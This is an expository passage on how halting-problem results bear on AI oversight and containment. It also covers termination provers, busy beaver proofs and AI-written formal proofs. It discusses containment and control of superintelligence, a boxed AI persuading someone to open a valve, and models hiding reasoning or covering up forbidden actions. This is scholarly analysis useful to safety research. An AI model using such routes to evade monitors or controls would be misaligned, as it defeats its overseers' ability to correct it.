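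The time limit is essential because no program can tell in advance which questions this AI will eventually solve. More time can change "I don't know" to "I know" but never the reverse.

Someone who trusts this AI to be accurate can solve a problem that the AI can't. They can write a description of the first rate that runs the AI on this very question with longer and longer time limits. The description produces the digits of 1/2 as long as the AI prints "I don't know". If the AI ever prints "I know", the description produces later digits that make the AI's answer wrong. Since the AI is never wrong, it never prints "I know", so the rate is exactly 1/2 and any division of the time is correct.

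## What writers on AI have concluded about human oversight, and the replies

The results so far concern exact questions, such as whether an overseer can prove that a halting solver is never wrong. Several writers on AI go much further, concluding from these results or directly from Turing's that people will be unable to understand, contain or control very capable systems.

### From halting problems to incomprehensible AI

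Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, uses Charlesworth's theorem to support the claim that advanced AI is beyond human understanding. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he calls an AI unexplainable if, for some of its decisions, no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He calls an AI incomprehensible if, for some of its decisions, no human can completely understand any fully accurate explanation.

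Yampolskiy quotes Charlesworth's statement that no agent can satisfy "a rigorous and deductive interpretation of the self-comprehensibility challenge", and infers that a system that doesn't comprehend itself could not explain itself. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. No agent can deduce the correctness-related properties of a halting solver that has the agent's own capability, including one that reproduces the agent's own answers.
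2. An agent that cannot make these deductions does not comprehend itself.
3. A system that does not comprehend itself cannot explain itself.
4. So an advanced AI cannot explain itself.

Only premise 1 comes from the theorem. Premise 2 replaces Charlesworth's "rigorous and deductive" sense of comprehension with the everyday one.

Premise 3 fails even on Yampolskiy's own account of explanation. He holds that the ideal explanation of a decision is a proof that it is correct. A chess program, for example, might explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. The solver that searches the proofs of F answers only after finding a proof, so it could explain every answer it gives by printing that proof. But no reasoner who works only in F can prove that this solver gives no wrong answer about its own CheckMate.

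Yampolskiy has other arguments that don't depend on Charlesworth. One is about a neural network that weighs 100 facts about a mortgage applicant. A list of all 100 facts and their weights would be exact but useless, while an explanation that mentions only the two most important facts leaves out 98 others that contributed. This is a problem for many applicants, but not all. If the two facts outweigh anything the other 98 could add up to, they settle the decision, and the short explanation of why the bank refused the loan is exact.

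In another argument, explanation is a form of compression. There are fewer short texts than long ones, so no method can shorten every text without losing information. Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions have no explanation simpler than the whole model. The counting argument is correct, but it doesn't show that any particular AI's decisions are among the texts that can't be shortened. An explanation of one decision also doesn't need enough information to rebuild the model.

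Yampolskiy also argues that a human mind has finitely many states and so can never fully understand a mind with many more. But a binary counter with a million digits has 2^1,000,000 states, and one sentence is enough to explain what it does.

More plausibly, some accurate explanations will be too long or too difficult for anyone to follow. That would be a limit on human patience and intelligence, but the theorem applies even though Charlesworth's overseers have unlimited time.

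### From incomprehensible to uncontrollable

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that advanced AI "can't be fully controlled" and that the best we can hope for is safer AI. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. He accepts that people can verify and fully control a tic-tac-toe program, but holds that partial safety is not enough when human extinction is possible.

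Anyone who wants to support this conclusion with the Comprehensibility Theorem needs an extra premise:

1. People cannot deduce the correctness-related properties of software that matches them on halting problems.
2. People can fully control software only if they can make these deductions.
3. So people cannot fully control software that matches them on halting problems.

The theorem does not establish premise 2. People who don't know whether a solver is ever wrong can still switch it off after an hour, keep it disconnected from other machines, or accept only answers that come with proofs. These measures might fail against a system far more capable than its overseers, depending on what the system can do and what it has access to.

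Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, are more careful about what the theorem covers. Their survey lists more than 40 impossibility results and marks whether each has a proof. They mark Yampolskiy's 2019 argument for incomprehensibility as unproven, noting that it equates explanation with proof. They mark Charlesworth's theorem as proven, with the note "comprehension=producing proof and halting games". They give a qualified yes to the uncontrollability of AI, whose proof they describe as less than rigorous and holding "under degenerate conditions".

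Brcic and Yampolskiy still end with a broad conclusion, that the limits of deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security. Their reasoning seems to be:

1. For some kinds of question about programs, no method of deduction can settle every case.
2. A 100% guarantee of security requires deduction.
3. So nobody can have a 100% guarantee of security.

The argument is missing a step from "not every case" to "no case". A short proof shows that the watching solver is never wrong about any program. If the proof system is sound, this is a complete guarantee about the solver's code. The proof doesn't cover a faulty chip in the computer that runs the solver or show whether a solver that never errs is what users need.

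### A test for harmful programs

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, start from Turing's result and don't use Charlesworth's. They imagine that experts have isolated a superintelligent AI and want to find out whether it is safe to release. The experts would like a program, Harm, that receives the AI's program R and its input D, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running R on D would harm humans. Alfonseca and colleagues prove that Harm cannot exist:

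1. Suppose that Harm exists.
2. Take any program T and input I, and write a program HaltHarm that runs T on I and then does something harmful.
3. Running T harms nobody, because T is isolated from the outside world. So HaltHarm is harmful if and only if T halts on I.
4. Harm could therefore solve every halting problem by examining HaltHarm, which contradicts Turing's result.

This is essentially Rice's theorem applied to harm. To extend it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate every program, that D can be any input, and that R's language contains at least one harmful operation. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem, and that in practice people will have to accept some rate of error when deciding whether a machine is harmful.

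The conclusion about errors doesn't follow if a checker is allowed to be cautious. A checker could approve a program only if it finds a proof of harmlessness within a day, and reject it otherwise. If the proof system is sound, this checker never approves a harmful program. It rejects some harmless ones, and may reject every program that anyone wants to use, which makes it less useful but no less safe.

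Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", the machines of a given size that write the most symbols before halting. When they wrote, about 40 machines with only five states had not been proved either to halt or to run forever, and they point out that a superintelligence would be vastly more complicated. Researchers settled the remaining five-state machines in 2024. Undecidability means that no single method works for every size, but, as Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge, it does not rule out settling the question for a particular size.

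### One program and every program

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published a reply within weeks, after press reports had presented the paper as showing that safe AI is impossible. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the theorem but points out that engineers need to know about the particular program they are building. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, anyone can predict the behaviour of a program that only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops.

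That program is too simple to be much comfort, so consider a computer connected to a valve that must stay closed. Here are two programs for it:

```
Program 1:
    read a program p
    run p in simulated memory
    open the valve

Program 2:
    read a program p
    run p in simulated memory
    print the result as text
```

Program 1 opens the valve if and only if p halts, so no method can tell for every p whether the valve will open. The question can therefore be undecidable even for a single fixed program, if its input can be anything. But someone deciding whether to install Program 1 can easily see that it is unsafe, because any p that halts will open the valve.

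Program 2 can also run any p, and no method can tell for every p whether it will print anything. But a short argument shows that Program 2 never opens the valve, whichever of the infinitely many possible inputs it gets. The simulated program can only change simulated memory, and Program 2 has no instruction that operates the valve.

Alfonseca and colleagues expected this kind of objection. They replied that formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains, whereas a superintelligence would need a general programming language and information about the whole world. CSER answers that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. Even that restriction may be unnecessary, since Program 2 runs arbitrary programs and stays safe by keeping them away from the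 valve. Alfonseca and colleagues use the same separation in step 3 of their proof, when they say that running T harms nobody.

CSER goes too far in claiming that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. The Goldbach program has only four lines, and nobody designed it to be unpredictable.

The proof about Program 2 also doesn't show that the program is harmless. Its printed text might persuade someone to open the valve by hand, and Alfonseca and colleagues mention such manipulation as a weakness of AIs that only answer questions. "The valve stays closed" is easy to define exactly, but nobody has an exact definition of "harms humans" that covers everything people care about. CSER concedes that complex programs can have unintended consequences that are very hard to predict in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

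Later writers have also drawn conclusions about a single program from a result about all programs. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, treats the question of whether a superintelligence will ever act harmfully as equivalent to the halting problem, and recommends spending resources on managing risks rather than on complete containment. The recommendation may well be right, but the vagueness of "harm" and the complexity of real systems are better reasons for it than undecidability.

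CSER's reply works less well against Charlesworth's theorem, which already concerns one particular solver. If that solver matches its overseer on halting problems, tidier code doesn't help the overseer. The solver that searches F's proofs already has short, orderly code.

### Building systems from proven parts

Gabriel Melo and colleagues at the Instituto Tecnológico de Aeronáutica in Brazil accept the undecidability result and ask what designers should do about it. They set out their argument in a preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo et al., 2024), and keep it in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo et al., 2025), which adds material on AI agents.

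They assume that there is already a "judge", a program that receives an AI's input and output and approves or disapproves. An AI is aligned if the judge approves its output for every input. No verifier can correctly decide whether an AI is aligned for every AI, for much the same reason that no solver is right about its own CheckMate.

But designers can start with a few simple components that they have proved aligned, and combine them only in ways that they have proved preserve alignment. Every system built this way is aligned, and there are infinitely many such systems. Melo and colleagues conclude that designers should build alignment into a system's architecture instead of trying to establish it afterwards for an arbitrary model.

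Their simplest design is a filter. The AI produces an output, the judge examines it, and if the judge disapproves, the system instead gives a harmless default output that the judge is known to approve. The filter works for any AI that always halts, however badly designed the rest of it is. But it may make the system much less useful, since a system that always gives the default output also counts as aligned.

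The filter needs an output to examine, so the AI has to finish running. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations, so it always finishes. A language model produces text piece by piece until it generates an end marker, and it might never generate one, so developers impose a maximum length. An AI agent runs the model repeatedly in a loop that also has no guaranteed end. Melo and colleagues therefore propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps.

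They also claim that if a system always halts, its other properties become decidable. This is true only if the inputs are also limited. For any program T, one can build a system that receives a number n, runs T for n steps, and gives a disapproved output if T has halted by then and an approved output otherwise. This system always halts, but it is aligned if and only if T never halts, so no method can decide for every system of this type whether it is aligned.

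A fixed input size of L bits gives Melo and colleagues the limit they need for a neural network, because one could in principle check all 2^L inputs, though this is infeasible when L is large. The filter doesn't need such a limit because it examines only the output that the system has just produced.

As an alternative to the counter, Melo and colleagues suggest giving the AI a utility function (a score that it tries to maximise) with a penalty that grows over time until it exceeds any possible reward. They say this guarantees that the AI halts, but it does so only if the AI maximises that score and is able to stop. The first condition assumes that the AI pursues the objective its designers gave it, and whether it does is the question they set out to answer. A counter outside the AI doesn't depend on what the AI pursues.

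Melo and colleagues say that guaranteeing that a system halts does not guarantee that it is aligned, and that writing the judge is the main practical difficulty. An agent's actions may be acceptable individually but harmful together, so a judge that checks only single outputs isn't enough.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

A proof about today's program might not apply after the program has changed itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues from this that no AI can be both truly general and certifiably safe as it develops. The paper, from June 2026, relies on the following definitions:

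- An alignment property is a set of functions that count as safe behaviour. Some functions must be in the set and others outside it.
- A general AI can carry out any computation and can modify itself without restriction. A narrow AI works within a simpler mathematical structure in which an algorithm can settle every question.
- Self-modification is a computable rule, Φ, that turns any program into its successor. Two programs with the same behaviour must have successors with the same behaviour, even if their code differs.

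The main theorem also assumes that a program that never gives any output is unsafe and has an unsafe successor, and that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A program is "steady" if it and its successor are both safe or both unsafe. The condition on Φ ensures that steadiness depends only on behaviour. The program that never gives any output is steady, and a safe program that Φ makes unsafe is not, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is steady.

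Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an algorithm can certify a system's continued safety only if the system's behaviour eventually stops changing, and that such a system is no longer general. This doesn't follow, for the reason CSER gave in 2021. The theorem is about a method that works for every program, but the conclusion is about a single system and its successors.

The valve gives a counterexample. Suppose a program is safe if it answers the question "which version are you?" with a whole number and never opens the valve. Version 1 answers "1" and otherwise behaves like Program 2. Φ produces a successor as follows:

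1. The successor asks its predecessor for its version number. If it gets no answer, it waits forever.
2. If the number is 0, the successor loops forever, whatever its input.
3. If the number is 1 or more, the successor behaves like its predecessor, except that it gives a version number one higher.

This rule satisfies all the conditions of the theorem. It gives any safe program whose version number is 0 an unsafe successor, and it gives any silent program a silent successor. Therefore, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rule preserves its safety.

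But every program in the series that starts with version 1 is safe. The version number only goes up, so it is never 0, and no successor gains the ability to open the valve. The series also never stops changing, because each version gives a different number. Every version can run arbitrary programs.

The change from one version to the next is trivial, and the system is not an artificial general intelligence. The example shows only that the paper's conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem's conditions. If an AI rewrites itself in ways its designers did not foresee, the designers may have no comparable argument. The earlier results on approving a successor suggest that the AI may not have one either.

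Gumbau Mezquita also replies to Melo and colleagues. Exhaustive search can check a fixed finite system, but Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no single algorithm can do the same for all finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a general AI needs this wider guarantee because it might turn into any finite system by modifying itself. A designer who limits the permitted changes does not need that guarantee. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this when discussing practice, saying that a small, fixed set of permitted changes can put a system outside the theorem's scope, though with less ability to improve. The paper also discusses making the system stop and pass a new check after each change.

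The paper also argues that one AI can't solve the problem by supervising another. A supervisor able to check a general AI would itself have to be general, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. The paper assumes that a weaker supervisor sees only how the AI behaves on a limited set of inputs. A system could then behave well on those inputs and badly on all the others, which is a fair warning about relying on tests. But a supervisor can also read the code, and a few lines of reasoning were enough to cover every input to Program 2.

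### Understanding a network's workings

Reading the code is little help with the most capable AI systems. They are neural networks with billions of numerical weights adjusted by training, and no programmer wrote the rules they follow. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside them.

This is a different kind of understanding from the one in Charlesworth's theorem, and an overseer can have either without the other. The overseer who works only in F understands the proof-searching solver's code but can't prove the solver correct. With Melo and colleagues' filter, an overseer can prove that the judge approves every output without knowing anything about how the network produces it. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that interpretability research will succeed or that it will fail.

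Researchers disagree about how well interpretability is going. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons in large language models are understandable after all. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the units examined had one main function, often with minor related ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important result but doubts that interpretability is close to solved, and notes that some interpretability researchers were much less excited than other commentators. Even if the figure holds up, knowing each unit's main function falls far short of knowing what billions of weights will do together on a new input.

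Two leading interpretability teams have meanwhile scaled back their aim of explaining networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that a complete account has proved difficult, and that the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months.

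The change came about partly because overseers are losing another source of information. They have relied heavily on the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Investigators also need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did something unwanted, such as attacking real computer systems or trying to cover up a forbidden action.

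Tools that translate a network's internal activity into ordinary text have proved more workable than a full account of its mechanisms. Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, although Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

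## How software that answers halting problems is checked in practice

People who cannot follow what happens inside a network can still check its answers if each one comes with evidence that a simpler program can verify. Some halting solvers, called termination provers, already work like this. Programmers use them to find loops that could freeze a program.

### Proving that a loop ends

Suppose that x and y are whole numbers and a program contains this loop:

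```
while x < y:
    x = x + 2
    y = y + 1
```

Each pass of the loop adds 2 to x and 1 to y, so the gap between them, y − x, shrinks by 1. The loop continues only while the gap is above 0, so it eventually stops whatever the starting values, even though both numbers keep rising. If x starts at 0 and y at 10, for example, it stops after ten passes.

A ranking function is a quantity that falls on every pass through a loop and cannot fall forever. To find one for a simple loop, a prover can try formulas of the form a·x + b·y and use algebra to find values of a and b that make the total fall on each pass. Here, a = −1 and b = 1 work.

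Some loops need more than one such quantity. In this one, the user's input decides which option the program takes:

```
while x > 0 and y > 0:
    either: x = x - 1
    or:     y = y - 1, and x = any whole number
```

Since x might jump from 1 to a million, nobody can say in advance how many passes the loop will make. But over any stretch of the run, from one pass to any later one, y falls if the program took the second option at least once, and x falls if it didn't. This is enough to prove that the run ends.

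In 2006, Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko described Terminator, a prover that applies this idea to Windows device drivers. Terminator collects ranking functions one at a time. When it finds a stretch of a run that might not lower any of the functions it has so far, it looks for another that covers that stretch.

### Proving that a loop never ends

If we change x + 2 to x + 1 in the first loop, the gap stays at 10 and the loop never ends. A program that checks whether the loop has returned to an earlier state would not detect this, because x and y grow forever and no state occurs twice.

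A prover can instead look for a recurring set of states. The run must be able to enter this set, and from every state in it, the loop must be able to make another pass that ends in the set. In the example, the set is all states in which x is less than y. Ashutosh Gupta and colleagues automated this search in 2008. Their program first looks for a path that enters a loop and could repeat it, and then for a recurring set that keeps the run in the loop.

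By Turing's result, no prover of either kind can succeed on every program, so real provers also have to be able to answer "unknown".

### Certificates

Finding a ranking function can take a long search, but checking one is often easy. For the first loop, a checker only has to confirm that y − x is at least 1 whenever x < y, and that (y + 1) − (x + 2) is one less than y − x. A prover can include the ranking function and these two claims with its answer as a certificate. The prover can be enormous and full of mistakes, because a correct checker will reject any certificate that doesn't prove the answer.

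René Thiemann and Christian Sternagel presented a checker of this kind, CeTA, in 2009. It checks termination proofs for rewrite systems, which are programs written as rules for replacing one expression with another. They proved CeTA's checking methods correct in Isabelle, a proof assistant, which is software for writing and checking formal proofs. They then generated the program from that proof.

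Certificates let an overseer use an unreliable prover without examining its code. Suppose a program runs the prover and passes on only the answers whose certificates the checker accepts. If the checker is correct, this program is partially correct whatever the prover does, so the overseer only has to prove that the checker is correct.

The Comprehensibility Theorem still applies to this combination. The combination has a CheckMate that it gives no answer for, and an overseer who has proved the checker correct can settle that CheckMate. The solver that searched the proofs of F was much like this combination, and an overseer who worked only in F couldn't prove that solver correct. In practice, people assume that the checker's logic is sound, which is the extra axiom this overseer lacked.

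### The software-verification competition

The International Competition on Software Verification, SV-COMP, tests provers on C programs with known answers. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) describes its 2025 termination category, which had 2,328 programs. About two-thirds terminate on every input, and the others run forever on at least one. PROTON, UAutomizer and AProVE took the first three places.

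The scoring treats wrong answers as much worse than silence:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct "terminates" | +2 |
| Correct "does not terminate", with a valid witness | +1 |
| Correct "does not terminate", without a valid witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrong "does not terminate" | −16 |
| Wrong "terminates" | −32 |

A witness is a certificate describing an infinite path through the program. A wrong "terminates" answer loses as many points as 16 correct ones earn. A solver that always answered "terminates" would be right about roughly two-thirds of the programs, but it would lose almost ten points per program on average if every program counted equally.

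A correct "terminates" earns full marks without any proof, because the organisers already know the answer. An overseer with a new program doesn't know the answer, so a high score does not show that the overseer could confirm the prover's answer.

### What people still have to trust

A certificate doesn't rule out a bug in the checker, a hardware error during the check, or an unproved assumption in the proof. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that one "sorry" left in a minor result lets Lean accept everything that depends on that result. It also points out that some shortcuts hand part of the checking to Lean's compiler, which is a much larger program than the core that checks proofs.

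The hardest part to trust is the specification, the exact statement that the proof is about. In a December 2025 discussion in the Lean Zulip chat archive, Violeta Hernández distinguished a proof that gets the software to accept a false statement from a valid proof of the wrong statement. Better checkers help only with the first problem.

The loop that adds 1 to both x and y shows how easily the second can happen. The proof that it never ends is correct if x and y can be whole numbers of any size. But many computers store whole numbers in 32 bits, and adding 1 to the largest one, 2,147,483,647, gives the most negative one. If y starts at 10 on such a machine, it wraps around after about 2.1 billion passes. Then x is no longer less than y, and the loop stops.

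A proof may also cover only part of the software. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes fed large numbers of test inputs to a verified version of the compression library zlib. The tests exposed a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The overflow was in the runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run.

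### All the machines with five states

In 2024 an online group finished settling the halting problem for every Turing machine with five states and two symbols. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group did it.

Such a machine moves along an endless tape of squares, each containing a 0 or a 1. Every square starts with a 0. A table lists, for each of the machine's five states and each symbol it might read, which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. The machine halts when it reaches an empty entry in the table.

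The busy beaver number S(5) is the largest number of steps that any of these machines takes before halting. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and the group later proved that no other machine runs longer and still halts. The earlier solver that answers "does not halt" after 1,000 steps made mistakes, but with a limit of 47,176,870 steps it is right about every five-state machine that starts on a blank tape.

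There are about 16.7 trillion possible tables, but most differ only in ways that don't matter. The enumeration starts with an empty table and runs the machine until it needs a missing entry. It then makes a copy for each way of filling in that entry, keeps only one of any copies that differ only in the names of their states, and repeats the process with each remaining copy. A machine that never reaches a missing entry never halts, and the rest of its table can stay empty. This left 181,385,789 machines.

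The group settled them with a series of programs they call deciders. A decider always finishes, and answers "halts", "does not halt" or "unknown". If one fails on a machine, the next one tries. In simplified form, the results were:

| Method | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| Short runs and loop detection | 175,373,810 |
| Closed sets based on short patterns of symbols | 6,005,142 |
| Closed sets based on repeated blocks of symbols | 6,577 |
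| Closed sets described by finite automata | 23 |
| Closed sets described by automata that also keep a count | 17 |
| Longer runs, up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 |
| Individual proofs | 13 |
| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 |

The loop detector looks for a sequence of states and symbols that occurs twice in a row. If the machine is back at the same square, it will repeat the sequence forever. It will also repeat it forever if it is at the same outer edge of the visited part of the tape both times, because it is then repeating the pattern further along the tape each time.

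The closed sets work much like the recurring sets above. A decider looks for a set of situations that contains the blank starting tape and has no halting situation in it. Each situation in the set must also lead to another one in the set. The set may include many situations that the machine never reaches, and this makes it easier to describe. (A finite automaton is a simple device that reads a row of symbols and accepts or rejects it, so one automaton can describe infinitely many tapes.)

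The deciders left thirteen machines unresolved. One of them, Skelet #1, eventually settles into a repeating pattern, but only after more than 5.4 × 10^51 steps, and each repetition takes over eight billion more. Another keeps two counters that both count in Fibonacci numbers, and would halt if they ever got out of sync. Skelet #17 was the last to be solved, and its formal proof is almost 7,000 lines long. The Skelet machines are named after Georgi Georgiev, known online as Skelet, who listed 43 unsolved machines in 2003.

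### How Coq checked the busy beaver proof

The project began in 2022 without a proof assistant. The author of each decider had to supply a written proof of its correctness, and someone else had to rewrite the decider independently and get the same results. Everyone also had to trust a database of 88,664,064 machines that remained after a first round of simulation.

In spring 2024 an anonymous contributor, mxdys, released a proof of the whole result in Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. It proves that each decider is correct, then runs the deciders inside Coq. It also enumerates the programs there, which most of the group had thought would take too much computing. Fallible people can make correct deductions about so many programs this way because they prove one general statement and a computer applies it 181 million times.

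Other programs found most of the 40 automata by brute force, and people built the largest by hand. The proof contains the finished automata as certificates, and Coq verifies that they meet the conditions for a closed set, without repeating the search.

The formal proof in Coq ruled out some errors that would have been hard to notice, such as a machine missing from the enumeration. It also confirmed that S(4) is 107, as Allen Brady had proved in 1983. Brady had settled the last machines by studying large printouts until it was clear, "to the author's satisfaction", that none would stop.

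People who trust Coq need to read only a 121-line file to see what it proved. The proof uses one axiom from Coq's standard library, that two functions are equal if they always give equal results. Coq experts looked for signs that the proof exploited a bug in Coq, and found none. Coq checks the whole proof in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores.

### Why six states are harder

The same kind of enumeration leaves about 33 billion six-state machines to consider. When Blanchard and colleagues wrote in September 2025, about 1,214 of them were still unsettled. Six-state machines are hard to settle partly because they can halt after far too many steps to simulate directly, and partly because deciding whether some of them halt means answering hard questions about numbers.

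The best known of these is Antihydra, whose behavior depends on a sequence that starts with 8. Each even number x is followed by 3x/2, and each odd number x by (3x − 1)/2, so the sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra halts if and only if, at some point, the sequence has contained more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If each number were odd or even at random with equal probability, the chance of this still happening would be less than 1 in 10^224,000,000. But the sequence isn't random, so this estimate proves nothing about it. Blanchard and colleagues note that poor probabilistic models have predicted with certainty that a machine would halt, even though other people had proved that it never does.

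Proofs about machines with more states run into limits of the kind Gödel found. A 748-state machine can search for a contradiction in ZF and halt only if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, ZF cannot prove that this machine runs forever, so it cannot prove the value of S(748) either.

Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6). They were partly joking, since Brady made the same prediction about S(5) in 1990.

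### Language models as termination provers

A language model can also act as a halting solver. Sultan and colleagues gave five models the SV-COMP programs and asked for a witness whenever a model answered "does not terminate". UAutomizer, the tool that came second in the competition, checked the witnesses.

Each model gave 20 answers for every program. The first scoring used one answer chosen at random. The second used ten answers drawn at random and counted the result as "unknown" unless all ten agreed. Under the second, GPT-5 scored 3,520 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have put them second and third in 2025. Abstaining helped the weaker models most, raising Qwen3-32B from 225 points to 2,895 and GPT-4o from −5,145 to 546.

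The published rates imply that about 3% of GPT-5's individual "does not terminate" answers were wrong, but only 41% of the correct ones came with a witness that UAutomizer accepted. Most of the rejected witnesses had the right format but did not describe a valid infinite path. An overseer who accepted only answers with valid witnesses would have discarded most of the correct answers.

Sultan and colleagues also tried asking for a condition on the input that makes the program run forever. For the loop that adds 1 to both numbers, this would be "x < y". Such a condition is easier to read than a witness, but someone still has to prove it is right.

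*CWM* (Copet et al., 2025) reports a similar test on C programs translated into Python. When allowed to reason, the paper's own model and Qwen3 each answered about 94% of the questions correctly on the first attempt. The test used labels, which the paper suggests replacing with formal proofs.

### Proofs written by AI

The newest models in these tests are from 2025, and AI has since become much better at writing proofs that a checker accepts. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argued that writing formal proofs is one of the best uses for language models because it doesn't matter if they make things up. The checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model has to try again.

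Anthropic reported a large example in October 2026, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Working with the verification company Theorem, it had Claude write proofs about 123 open-source libraries. According to a Russian-language account, РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where other software can call a library. Claude started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many inputs to see if it crashes. It turned each test into a mathematical specification and wrote a proof that the compiled machine code meets that specification. Rocq checked the proofs.

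Some of the proofs failed because the software was faulty. One image decoder had an error that appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, so ordinary tests were unlikely to find it. Claude repaired faulty libraries and wrote new proofs for the repaired versions. By comparison, experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

These proofs apply only to single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors in a simplified model of Linux, and they cover only the properties and inputs that each specification names. For example, a decoder proved never to crash could still produce the wrong picture.

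Claude also helped write the specifications, so someone has to read those. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that companies want to verify all kinds of software with AI, but someone must first say exactly how an application should behave, and its designers cannot foresee everything that will happen once people use it.

### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Researchers have also turned the Riemann hypothesis into a halting problem by building a 744-state Turing machine that halts if and only if the hypothesis is false. Mathematicians had been trying to settle the hypothesis since 1859. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof implies that the machine never halts.

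The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, far more than anyone could read. The following day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) The checks dealt with several of the weak points described above:

- **The statement.** Alpöge's theorem matches the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib states it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published a formal statement for Mathlib more than a year earlier, so the statement was not written to suit the proof.
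- **Hidden assumptions.** Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, as ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports.
- **Bugs in the checker.** Several checkers accepted the proof, including some that people had written independently in other programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean has had bugs, but that two separately written versions are unlikely to share one.
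- **Tampering.** Lean files can contain code that runs when someone opens them. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the checkers therefore worked on an exported copy that could not run anything.

Checking the proof took far less time than finding it. Alpöge and Claude worked on it for about six weeks. The checker con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds, and another, nanoda, took less than half an hour, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

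Mint also reports that two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, this guarantee must either rest on an assumption beyond Lean's own logic or cover only whether the checker applies Lean's rules correctly.

### Whether a proof needs readers

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that people believe a theorem after other mathematicians have read the proof, explained it to each other, found simpler versions and used the result in their own work, where a mistake would probably show up. In their view, a formal derivation alone doesn't persuade people. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought that proofs about programs would never go through this process, because they are too long and dull for anyone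 to want to read. They imagined a programmer who gives a short program to an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED", and they saw no reason to believe that result.

Readers found the flaw in Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, but it took them 11 years. A proof assistant is now much more reliable than readers at checking whether each step follows from earlier ones. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, says in Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) that the computer is "way pickier than I am".

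People still use the social process, but they now apply it to something smaller. With the busy beaver proof, they examined Coq and a file of 121 lines, so it didn't matter that the proof came from someone whose name they didn't know. With the Riemann proof, they examined the statement and the checkers. Thousands of other proofs have also used Lean's core, which is much the kind of testing De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought a theorem needs.

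Their argument still applies to specifications. Mathematicians have studied the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years and know many equivalent forms of it, so they would probably notice a mistake in the formal statement. Sutherland looked for such a mistake by checking whether known equivalents also follow from the proof. A specification that an AI has just derived from a fuzz test has had no such scrutiny, and the people who rely on the library may never look at it.

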